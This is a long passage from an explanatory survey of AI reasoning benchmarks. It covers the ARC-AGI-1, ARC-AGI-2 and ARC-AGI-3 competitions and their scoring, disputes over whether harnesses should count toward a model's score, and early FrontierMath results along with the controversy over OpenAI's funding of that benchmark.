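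Brute force soon becomes impractical as programs get longer. With 100 operations, there are a million possible sequences of three and 10 billion of five. But many ARC puzzles need only short programs. Together, the 2020 entries solved 49% of the private puzzles, nearly all by some form of brute-force search, the shortcut Chollet had worried about. Chollet and colleagues concluded that a large part of the benchmark gave no useful information about general intelligence.

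A language model can make the search more efficient by writing the candidate programs. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs per puzzle and debug the most promising ones. His system solved 43% of a semi-private set. Chollet and colleagues estimated that a similar system could reach 85% by writing about 100 million programs per puzzle, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles.

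### Test-time training

Language models that attempted the puzzles directly, with fixed weights, never scored above 11%. The teams that did best in 2024 had their models learn during the test:

1. Before the test, developers train a language model on a very large number of puzzles like those in ARC.
2. When a new puzzle arrives, the system makes altered copies of its examples, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colors.
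3. It trains on these copies, which produces a version of the model specialized in that one puzzle.
4. The specialized model predicts the finished grid directly, without writing a program.

The ARChitects, the team that won the 2024 competition, added a step that chose among several answers by favoring those that remained stable when the system altered the puzzle. Their system solved 53.5% of the private puzzles. MindsAI, which had pioneered the method for ARC, reached 55.5% but was not eligible for a prize because it did not publish its code. The rules allowed 12 hours on one graphics processor for 100 puzzles, or about seven minutes each.

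The leading systems also included program search, which tends to solve different puzzles from direct prediction. Chollet and colleagues say that direct prediction alone reached about 40%, so the fair comparison is between 11% without test-time training and about 40% with it, which is still a large improvement. Chollet wanted ARC to test the ability to learn a new rule from a few examples.

Chollet intended ARC to be a test for which nobody could generate practice data at will, but people have prepared for it using artificial puzzles. One public collection contains 400,000 of them, and a program called Re-ARC can produce unlimited new examples of the 400 public training puzzles. ARC's 100 private puzzles were also less secure than they seemed. All four competitions used the same 100, and the organizers reported around 10,000 scores on them, each of which could reveal a little about the hidden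 puzzles.

### OpenAI's o3 and refinement loops

In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did much better than any earlier system. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that it solved 76% of a semi-private set of 100 puzzles with low reasoning effort and 88% with high effort. The competition's grand prize was for reaching 85%, but o3 did not qualify to compete. If the semi-private puzzles are about as vulnerable to brute force as the private ones, o3 must have solved many that the 2020 programs could not. At low effort, o3 cost about $200 per puzzle, 800 times as much as the ARChitects' system.

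Researchers then found ways to get more out of existing models. The most important, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), is the *refinement loop*, in which a system proposes a rule or program, tries it on the puzzle's examples, and uses the errors to revise it until it gets every example right. Jeremy Berman's version writes its rules in plain language, while Eric Pang's writes Python programs and builds a library of reusable parts.

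The company Poetiq built a harness of this kind around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The harness raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. The model was the same, so the 23-point gain came entirely from the harness and the extra computation.

A long chain of reasoning may work in a similar way. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that its solution might not satisfy a puzzle's constraints and that it needed to look again. But extra reasoning is not always necessary. Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (short pieces of text) to reason through one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

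Refinement requires a way to check a proposed solution, and the examples in ARC puzzles provide one. Many problems outside ARC have no such check. Even in ARC, a rule can fit every example and still give the wrong answer for the new grid.

### What ARC-AGI-2 made harder

ARC Prize, the organization that now runs the competitions, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. According to its launch announcement (ARC Prize, 2025), it kept the puzzle format but removed from the evaluation sets every puzzle that a program had solved in the 2020 competition. It also studied where reasoning models failed and designed new puzzles around those weaknesses. In some, a symbol has a meaning beyond its appearance. In others, several rules interact, or the right rule depends on the context.

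More than 400 people tried the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. ARC Prize kept a puzzle for evaluation only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts, which is why it reports a score of 100% for a "human panel". The average person scored 60%. The table gives some of the scores at launch.

| Solver | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 64.2% | 60% | $17 |
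| o3-preview, low effort | 75.7% | 4% (estimate) | $200 |
| The ARChitects' 2024 system | 53.5% | 3% | $0.25 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 35% | 0% | $0.41 |
| GPT-4.5, without a reasoning stage | 10.3% | 0% | $0.29 |

People did about as well on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1, while models' scores fell almost to zero. The models had evidently not been solving ARC-AGI-1 the way people do, or their methods would have carried over better. But the drop was so large partly because ARC-AGI-2 was built around the weaknesses of current models, and a benchmark designed that way will start with low scores, as SuperGLUE did.

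The best score was 3.0% in May 2025, but scores soon rose. NVARC, the team that won that year's competition, reached 24% at $0.20 per puzzle by combining the ARChitects' approach with large amounts of artificial training data. In its review of the competition, ARC Prize (2025) lists Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model, with 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, and Poetiq's system as the best overall, with 54%. In July 2026, ARC Prize verified a score of 92.5%.

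OpenAI has reported a score of 95.0%, but that figure is self-reported. On a test of 120 puzzles, 92.5% and 95.0% differ by only three puzzles, too few to show which system is better. Both scores are more than 30 percentage points above the average person's. ARC-AGI-2 went from almost unsolved to nearly saturated in 14 months.

### Overfitting on knowledge

Overfitting usually means that a model has learned its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones, which a private test set will reveal. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet and colleagues describe a different problem, called *overfitting on knowledge*. A model trained on large amounts of public ARC material may do well on the private puzzles because they are so similar, even if it has never seen any of them. Chollet and colleagues believe this is happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

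ARC Prize gave Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzles as rows of digits, without mentioning ARC or colors. Its reasoning nevertheless included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC displays 3 as green and 6 as magenta, but nothing about the digits themselves suggests those colors, so the model must have learned ARC's color code in training and recognized the format.

This is strong evidence that the training data contained ARC material, which is unsurprising because the public puzzles have been online since 2019. It does not show that the model had seen any private puzzle, or that knowing the color code helped it find any of the rules. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much this kind of knowledge raises scores or tell whether it got into the models deliberately or by accident. Researchers could estimate the effect by replacing the digits with unfamiliar symbols and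 measuring how much the scores fell, much as Chen and colleagues renamed the files and functions in SWE-bench.

The design of ARC-AGI-2 makes the problem more likely. ARC Prize calibrated the public, semi-private and private evaluation sets so that all three came from the same distribution and their scores would be comparable. The public puzzles are therefore ideal practice for the private ones, which is the weakness Goel saw in private tests generally.

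### Small networks that never saw the internet

Knowledge coverage does not seem to be the only explanation for ARC scores, because a system with almost no training data can solve some of the puzzles. Chollet and colleagues report that CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and a co-author, has only 76,000 parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each on an ordinary graphics card.

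CompressARC looks for the shortest description of a puzzle. Its neural network starts with random weights, and training adjusts them to reproduce the puzzle's grids while penalizing the amount of information the network stores. A rule that links each starting grid to its finished grid takes much less information than describing every grid separately. The network then uses the compact description it has found to fill in the missing grid.

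The network was not trained on earlier puzzles, so memorization cannot explain this result. But its designers built certain symmetries into it, which count as priors in Chollet's formula. The brute-force programs of 2020 also reached about 20%, so CompressARC may be solving mainly the easier puzzles. It solved only 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters and is not pretrained on general text. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers. In each step, it updates the notes several times using the puzzle, the draft and the existing notes, then uses the new notes to revise the draft. It gives its answer after up to 16 steps. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

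These networks show that a system can solve a fair number of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without broad knowledge. They do much worse on ARC-AGI-2, where commercial models had reached 37.6% by late 2025. Practice on similar puzzles could explain the commercial models' advantage, but so could their vastly larger size, and no experiment has separated the two explanations.

Chollet and colleagues credit reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence". Fluid intelligence is psychologists' term for the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge. In their view, these models can adapt to tasks somewhat different from anything in their training data, as long as that data covers the general subject well. They add that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in this way, but offer no experiment to support the comparison.

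### Do models find the intended rule?

A correct grid does not show which rule a model used. To find out, Beger and colleagues, including Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, asked three reasoning models to state their rules as well as draw the grids. They used 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler set in the same format that groups puzzles by concepts such as "inside and outside". *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which introduced the set, reported that people did much better on it than any machine at the time.

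By 2025 that was no longer true of puzzles presented as digits. The table shows the percentage of grids that were correct on a single attempt. The models used medium reasoning effort.

| Solver | Puzzles as digits | Puzzles as pictures | Pictures, with Python tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | not tested | 73.0 | not tested |

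The researchers then sorted the stated rules by hand. They labeled a rule *correct-intended* if it fit the examples using the concept the puzzle was about, *correct-unintended* if it fit them in some other way, and *incorrect* if it did not fit them.

One puzzle requires removing the top and bottom objects from a grid. A human participant and Claude both stated that rule. Gemini instead sorted the objects by size, broke ties by color number, and removed the first two. This happened to fit all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle. Claude looked for the least frequent colors and chose the one with the second-smallest number, which gave the right answer and would count as a success if only accuracy were measured.

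These rules are shortcuts of the kind Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated with stars and moons. They also depend on the digits, which are arbitrary labels for the colors. Under a different numbering, Claude's rule might have produced a different color. People saw the puzzles as pictures, so they had no numbers to sort by. A refinement loop would have accepted both rules, since both fit every example.

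Beger and colleagues found that when the puzzles were given as digits, even the best models stated the intended rule considerably less often than people did. When the puzzles were given as pictures, the models often described the intended rule but failed to produce the right grid, partly because they misjudged its size. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' ability at abstraction with digits and understated it with pictures.

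A model's stated rule may not be how it solved the puzzle, but in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the grid matched the rule. The comparison with people is less certain, because the human data include rules only for puzzles that people solved correctly. The study tested models from 2025, so it does not show whether models that later scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 still rely on unintended rules.

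In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested newer models without relying on the models' explanations. They generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, each with ten test grids instead of the usual one to three. A model that has found the right rule should get all ten right, apart from mistakes in applying it. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

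If the best model's errors had been random, it would have gotten all ten grids right on only about 1% of the puzzles. The consistent successes suggest that models find a reliable rule for some puzzles. On many others, they have a rule that works for only some grids, or they make mistakes applying the right rule. The best model scored 83% on puzzles about the center of a grid but only 33% on those about counting.

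The researchers also examined how the models represent the puzzles internally. Puzzles that involve the same operation, such as moving or recoloring an object, had similar representations even when their rules were quite different. Puzzles that share a broader concept, such as "inside and outside," had less similar representations. The models therefore appear to have formed some general abstractions, though not mainly the ones ConceptARC was built around.

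Mondorf and colleagues tested only models with publicly available weights, so the leading commercial systems may be more consistent. They also tested the Tiny Recursive Model, which got only 7% of the new grids right after training from scratch on their generated puzzles. Its 45% score on ARC-AGI-1 poorly predicted its performance on different puzzles in the same format.

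## Interactive games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

Every puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 comes with worked examples. In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games without instructions, which players have to figure out by trying actions and seeing what happens. The best score at the time was below 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, and people disagreed about which figure measured the model.

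### Working out what the game is

The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. Each game uses some of seven controls: five keys, an undo button, and a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes do not help. The prompt tells an AI model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what winning involves.

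ARC Prize wanted to test four abilities together, as the game cd82 illustrates. The player first has to *explore* by trying the controls, then *model* the rules by noticing that one key turns a container and another pours paint. The player isn't told what the paint is for and must *infer the goal*, which is to copy a small picture in the top left corner. Finally, the player has to *plan* a series of turns and pours that produces the picture. The earlier benchmarks tested mainly modeling, since their examples supplied the information and made the goal clear.

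### Building the games and trying them on people

ARC Prize set up its own game studio. Its designers could rely only on Core Knowledge, the same basic assumptions about objects, movement and geometry as in the earlier puzzles. They avoided numbers, letters, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". The games' names are four-character codes, because a descriptive name might give away the goal.

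Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. The designers also ran automatic checks:

- To make sure that two games were different enough, they asked whether a single program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs put together. If so, the games were probably too similar.
- To make sure that luck was not enough, they had programs press buttons at random. Beyond the tutorial, random play should not win a level more than once in 10,000 tries.

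ARC Prize published 25 of the games and withheld 110, half in a semi-private set for testing commercial models and half in a fully private set for its competition. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics from the public ones. ARC Prize suspects that models overfit on knowledge in ARC-AGI-2, and it made the private games different to limit this.

Members of the public then tried the games at a test center in San Francisco. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. Altogether, 486 people tried 414 candidate games.

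ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least one person solved each game, not that most people can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. The public games are easier than the private ones, so the completion rate for the private games is probably lower.

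### A score based on the number of moves

A system's score depends on which levels it completes and how many actions it takes. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model can reason or run its own calculations without limit and not add to the total.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* explains the rule. Let *h* be the number of actions in the human baseline for a level, and *a* the number that the machine took. The score for a completed level is:

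$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

If the baseline is 10 actions, the scores are as follows.

| Actions the machine takes | Level score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 115% (the cap; 400% without it) |
| 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

The last row is partly hypothetical. To save money, ARC Prize decided at launch to stop official runs once a model had used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so the run for the machine in that row would have ended after 50 actions with a score of zero.

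Without the squaring, a machine that took twice as many actions as the baseline would get 50%, which ARC Prize considered too generous. It wanted to penalize systems that try everything until something works, as the top two entries in a 2025 preview competition had done. The winner, StochasticGoose, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

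A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. Suppose a game has five levels, and a machine matches the baseline on the first two, takes twice as many actions on the next two, and fails the last. Its score is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1) / 15, or about 32%. A second cap prevents very fast play on early levels from making up for missing later ones. In the same game, a machine that completes only the first four levels can score at most 10/15, or 67%, however few actions it takes. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

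ARC Prize changed the human baseline in April 2026. It had originally used the second-best player on each level, but in at least one game an unlucky early choice could put that number out of reach. It now uses the median player, or the slower of the two middle players if the number is even. Only people who completed the level count, so those who got stuck do not make the baseline easier to reach. ARC Prize also raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%, so that one slow level would not spoil an otherwise excellent game. (The launch paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%.)

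These changes slightly altered the launch results. The Decoder reported in March that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.25%. After rescoring, Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% and Gemini had 0.40%.

An ARC-AGI-3 score can't be compared with a score on ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2, which is the share of puzzles solved. A system could score 25% on ARC-AGI-3 by completing every level with twice the baseline number of actions, or by playing a quarter of the games as efficiently as the baseline and completing no levels in the rest. A model that completed every level with 3.6 times the baseline number of actions would score 7.8%, but the blogger Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, treats that score as if it meant solving fewer than one game in ten. He also says that people reliably score above 90%, which cannot be right for the average participant,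 since most attempts at even the public games ended before the last level.

### New games mistaken for old ones

The first models failed in ways that can't be seen from their near-zero scores. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each game and had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it. A person then checked the findings.

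The most common problem was that a model identified what an action did but not why that mattered. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined these facts into a plan for copying the picture.

Models also mistook the new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and Breakout. GPT-5.5 took ls20, which is about combining keys, for Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks. It inferred the rules of the whole game from a superficial resemblance, then wasted moves on actions that would have made sense in Breakout. The models of 2024 made a similar mistake when they subtracted the small kiwis, because they also matched a new problem to a type they knew. Broad training data can make such errors more likely, because it includes more games that a model can confuse with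 the new one.

The model sometimes won a level without working out its rules. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions on the false hypothesis that a click teleported its character. The first level could be won despite this error, but the second required pushing and matching shapes. The model kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

The two models had different weaknesses. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory quickly and stick to it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and sometimes mentioned the right one, but did not commit to it. This comparison is less certain than the individual examples because GPT-5.5 did not output its reasoning in the normal test, so ARC Prize had to use a separate mode that prompted the model to describe it.

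### From 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months

Scores rose slowly at first. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%. On 24 July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the model had scored 30.16% and completed five public games no model had beaten before. Astra followed with 62.7% on 3 September. If GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Astra had each completed every level, with constant efficiency across levels, their scores would mean they took about 3.6, 1.8 and 1.3 times as many actions as the human baseline, respectively.

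The earliest scores are not strictly comparable with the later ones because the prompt changed. From the start, ARC Prize had carried each of a model's replies forward to its next turn. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the organization later reworded the prompt to invite models to leave themselves notes in those replies. It did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000. The new wording may have helped later models, but it cannot explain the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%, which happened after the change.

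### What counts as the system being tested

ARC Prize does not accept harnesses designed for ARC-AGI-3 on its official leaderboard, because it wants to measure the intelligence of the model, not of the people who wrote the software around it. To show that such a harness can make a score meaningless, it released one that gets 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves.

It also reports an experiment with more realistic software, a harness from researchers at Duke University that let a model write Python code to search its own history of moves. The researchers had access to three of the public games while building it, and ARC Prize then tested it on all 25. On a variant of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

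*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success with such a harness on games its designers have seen does not carry over to unseen games. These two results are weak evidence for that, because neither game was among the three the Duke team had worked with. The harness apparently did carry over to one new game, tr87, and failed on another, bp35. People also found bp35 much harder, with two of 14 players finishing it, compared with six of 12 for tr87. The experiment does show that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and use the controls, so difficulty with these was not what had kept its score at zero.

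ARC Prize still encourages work on harnesses. It lists their scores, which it does not verify, on a separate leaderboard and allows harnesses in its Kaggle competition. ARC Prize (2026) gave the first interim prize in that competition to The Duck, by Tufa Labs, in which a small open model plays each game by writing and running Python. Harnesses can score very high on the public games. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has a self-reported score of 99.95%, achieved with a harness that wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. Replaying human moves scores 100% on the same games, so that result is little evidence of how a system would do on new ones.

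A harder question is whether a general-purpose memory should count as a harness in this sense. OpenAI raised it in July, in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company had been puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. It blamed two features of the official test, which Noqta, a technology website, describes:

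- The harness threw away the model's reasoning after every action. The model could see that it had moved a purple block, for example, but not the idea that had made the move worth trying.
- Once the conversation was longer than about 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part, which contained what the model had first learned about the game.

OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings it already offered to customers. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's chain of thought from one action to the next, and *compaction* replaces old material with a summary instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text per game. In cd82, the paint game, it completed all six levels. These scores aren't comparable with the model's official score of 7.8%, which comes from the harder semi-private games.

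According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standardized setup without provider-specific settings to make the comparison fair. Part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage by accessing them through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had.

For Astra, ARC Prize ran both kinds of test on the semi-private games. The *Standard harness* carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The *Provider Adapter* also preserves the model's reasoning between actions, in a form outsiders cannot read, and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs for the whole set.

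| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

More reasoning lowered the total cost here, although it usually raises it, because Astra needed fewer actions and every action requires another call to the model. More effort also raised the score considerably with the Standard harness. It made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter, where scores no longer distinguish the four effort settings.

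Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. She also corrects a widely repeated comparison, which had appeared in her own publication, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Those scores come from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

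But her headline is overstated. GPT-5.6 Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction in OpenAI's July experiment, and it scored only 38.3% on the easier public games. OpenAI's setup may have differed from ARC Prize's adapter in some details, but a difference of about 60 points must be due largely to the model. With the Standard harness, Astra also scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol. The high score required both a better model and a way to retain its reasoning.

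The main argument for treating this memory as outside help is that it makes scores harder to compare. If each company supplies its own system for storing and summarizing what a model has learned, a difference between two scores may come from the models or from those systems. ARC Prize also cannot read the stored reasoning to check exactly what it contains. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple way to remember things. It also tests a useful skill, recognizing what is worth writing down.

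On the other hand, a person playing one of these games remembers why they made their last move. The people in San Francisco would have done much worse if they had forgotten their reasoning after every action and kept only a few notes. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about ARC-AGI-3 or strategies for it, and OpenAI's customers use them for other work. Using them is therefore not preparation for particular games or for this type of game, the two kinds of overfitting that ARC Prize's rules were written to prevent.

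ARC Prize's own position also makes it hard to exclude them. ARC Prize lets models use any tools their makers run behind the interface, where it cannot see them. It expects the best ideas from harnesses to be built into models eventually, as happened with chains of reasoning, which began as a technique that outsiders applied to GPT-3. If OpenAI had built the same memory into Astra rather than offering it as a setting, the Standard harness might have given a much higher score to what was in practice the same system.

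Counting the memory as part of the system is easier to justify when the goal is to measure what Astra can do. The Standard score is more useful for comparing Astra with other companies' models, but it does not measure the model alone, because the Standard harness also determines what a model remembers. ARC Prize also changed that harness's prompt partway through the year. It now publishes both scores and labels each with the harness used.

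### Fewer moves than the median player

Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, which is evidence against brute force as an explanation. A system that tried every control in every position would have used far more actions than people, and the squared ratio would have given it a very low score.

ARC Prize reports that Astra also found solutions by writing down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand for keeping track of the situation and planning moves. With an accurate set of rules, a model can work out the consequences of a move without making it. Opus 5 had done something similar in July. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, it translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, which ARC Prize had not seen a model do before. The earlier models Opus 4.7 and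 GPT-5.5 saw what their actions did but could not turn those observations into reliable rules.

Counting only actions favors this approach, because planning doesn't count against the score. ARC Prize measures efficiency only by actions, partly because both people and machines can be scored on them, but acknowledges that time and computing are also resources. By cost, Astra is still far less efficient than a person. Its 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. The human testers attempted about nine games in a session, so ARC Prize paid them roughly $14 per game plus any bonus. ARC Prize estimates that the energy their brains used cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

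The number of actions a system takes also shows how much experience it needed within the game, which scores on the earlier ARC puzzles did not. Neither measure indicates what priors the system started with.

### What Astra may have practiced

In April, when every model scored below 1%, Chollet said that rapid improvement would represent real progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It later called Astra's results meaningful progress toward generalization, but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. How much progress the results represent depends partly on whether Astra was trained on similar games, which is not publicly known. ARC Prize's report on Astra does not describe the model's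 training data.

OpenAI had the opportunity to train for ARC-AGI-3. The format has been public since the preview in summer 2025, and anyone can play the 25 public games. A developer could commission or generate thousands of games with the same grid and controls, then reward a model for winning them in few moves. Goel's argument that a description of a test is enough to train for it applies here, although ARC Prize made such training harder by giving the private games different mechanics. ARC Prize also acknowledges a small risk that the semi-private games could leak during testing.

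One might look for the effects of such practice with an outside test such as Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games maintained by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, although it had beaten the Fable models on ARC-AGI-3 by about 10 points. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was also much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game built on common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

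Ning says this pattern fits a model trained on data from this genre of game, though Witness cannot show what data Anthropic used. If he is right, part of Opus 5's 30.16% came from knowledge coverage. The same could be true of Astra, but finding out would require a similar test on unfamiliar games. Astra's notes are not enough to tell, because a model that had practiced on thousands of puzzle games might write down the rules of a new one as neatly as a model that had never seen such a game.

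On 28 October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) still gave the same two scores for Astra. When ARC Prize announced the scores, it did not name a successor to ARC-AGI-3. It noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves.

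## Research mathematics: FrontierMath and unsolved problems

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI announced in November 2024, requires a great deal of specialist knowledge, unlike the games in ARC-AGI-3. Epoch AI commissioned new problems so that models could not recall the answers. By September 2026 the best model had solved nearly all of the benchmark's hardest problems, and Epoch AI had begun testing models on problems that nobody had solved.

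### New problems with answers that are hard to guess

FrontierMath contains several hundred problems written by specialists, covering most branches of modern mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 as research-level. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days.

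Every problem has a definite answer that a computer can check. The model may run Python programs while it works, and it finishes by submitting a short program that outputs its answer. The problems were meant to give someone who had not done the mathematics less than a 1% chance of guessing right. For example, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives 281,718,171,540 as the answer to one published problem as first worded. The grader checks only the final answer, so a model that spots the right formula in numerical data gets full credit even if it can't prove the formula.

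A sample problem in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* concerns the *order* of a number with respect to a prime *p*, which is the smallest positive exponent for which the number raised to that exponent leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. The powers of 2 leave remainders of 2, 4 and 1 when divided by 7, so the order of 2 is 3. The powers of 3 leave 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so the order of 3 is 6. In simplified form, the task is to find the proportion of all primes for which the order of 2 is greater than the order of 3, to six decimal places. (The full statement replaces each order with an approximation and takes a limit.) Checking a few million primes by computer would give only about three decimal places. Six places would require checking hundreds of billions of primes, but each program a model runs is limited to 30 seconds. The model therefore needs to use the theory of how orders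 are distributed.

Epoch AI has published only 12 of the problems. This helps keep the questions out of training data, but the mathematics behind them may still be there, and Epoch AI did not try to exclude it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that models may search the web, because looking up papers is a legitimate part of the work. When Epoch AI analyzed repeated runs on the benchmark, it found that ChatGPT Agent had solved 14 problems that no other model had. ChatGPT Agent was the only model in the comparison with a web search tool. No FrontierMath problem can be solved by lookup alone, but the problem writers intended some to require adapting published work.

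### OpenAI's access to the problems

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it reported a FrontierMath score of just over 25%. Epoch AI first disclosed that same day that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reports that an Epoch AI contractor then complained on LessWrong that mathematicians who contributed problems had not known about the funding. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure.

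Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was then finalizing. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. The contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but many of them had not heard even that. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part.

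The Decoder reports that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. A commenter on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* urged Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing and offered to bet that OpenAI would refuse. A company could keep such a promise and still study the problems to decide what kinds of mathematics to train its models on. OpenAI also ran the o3 evaluation itself, so the score had not been independently checked when it was announced.

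Later results can test whether OpenAI's access helped its models. If the models had learned the solutions OpenAI held, they should have done worse on the problems Epoch AI held back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's performance on the two sets of problems.

| Problems | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
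| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. This is fairly good evidence against large-scale memorization of the solutions, especially in Tier 4, where OpenAI didn't have even the held-out problem statements. A modest advantage on Tiers 1 to 3 remains possible.

### Tier 4 from about 5% to 97.6%

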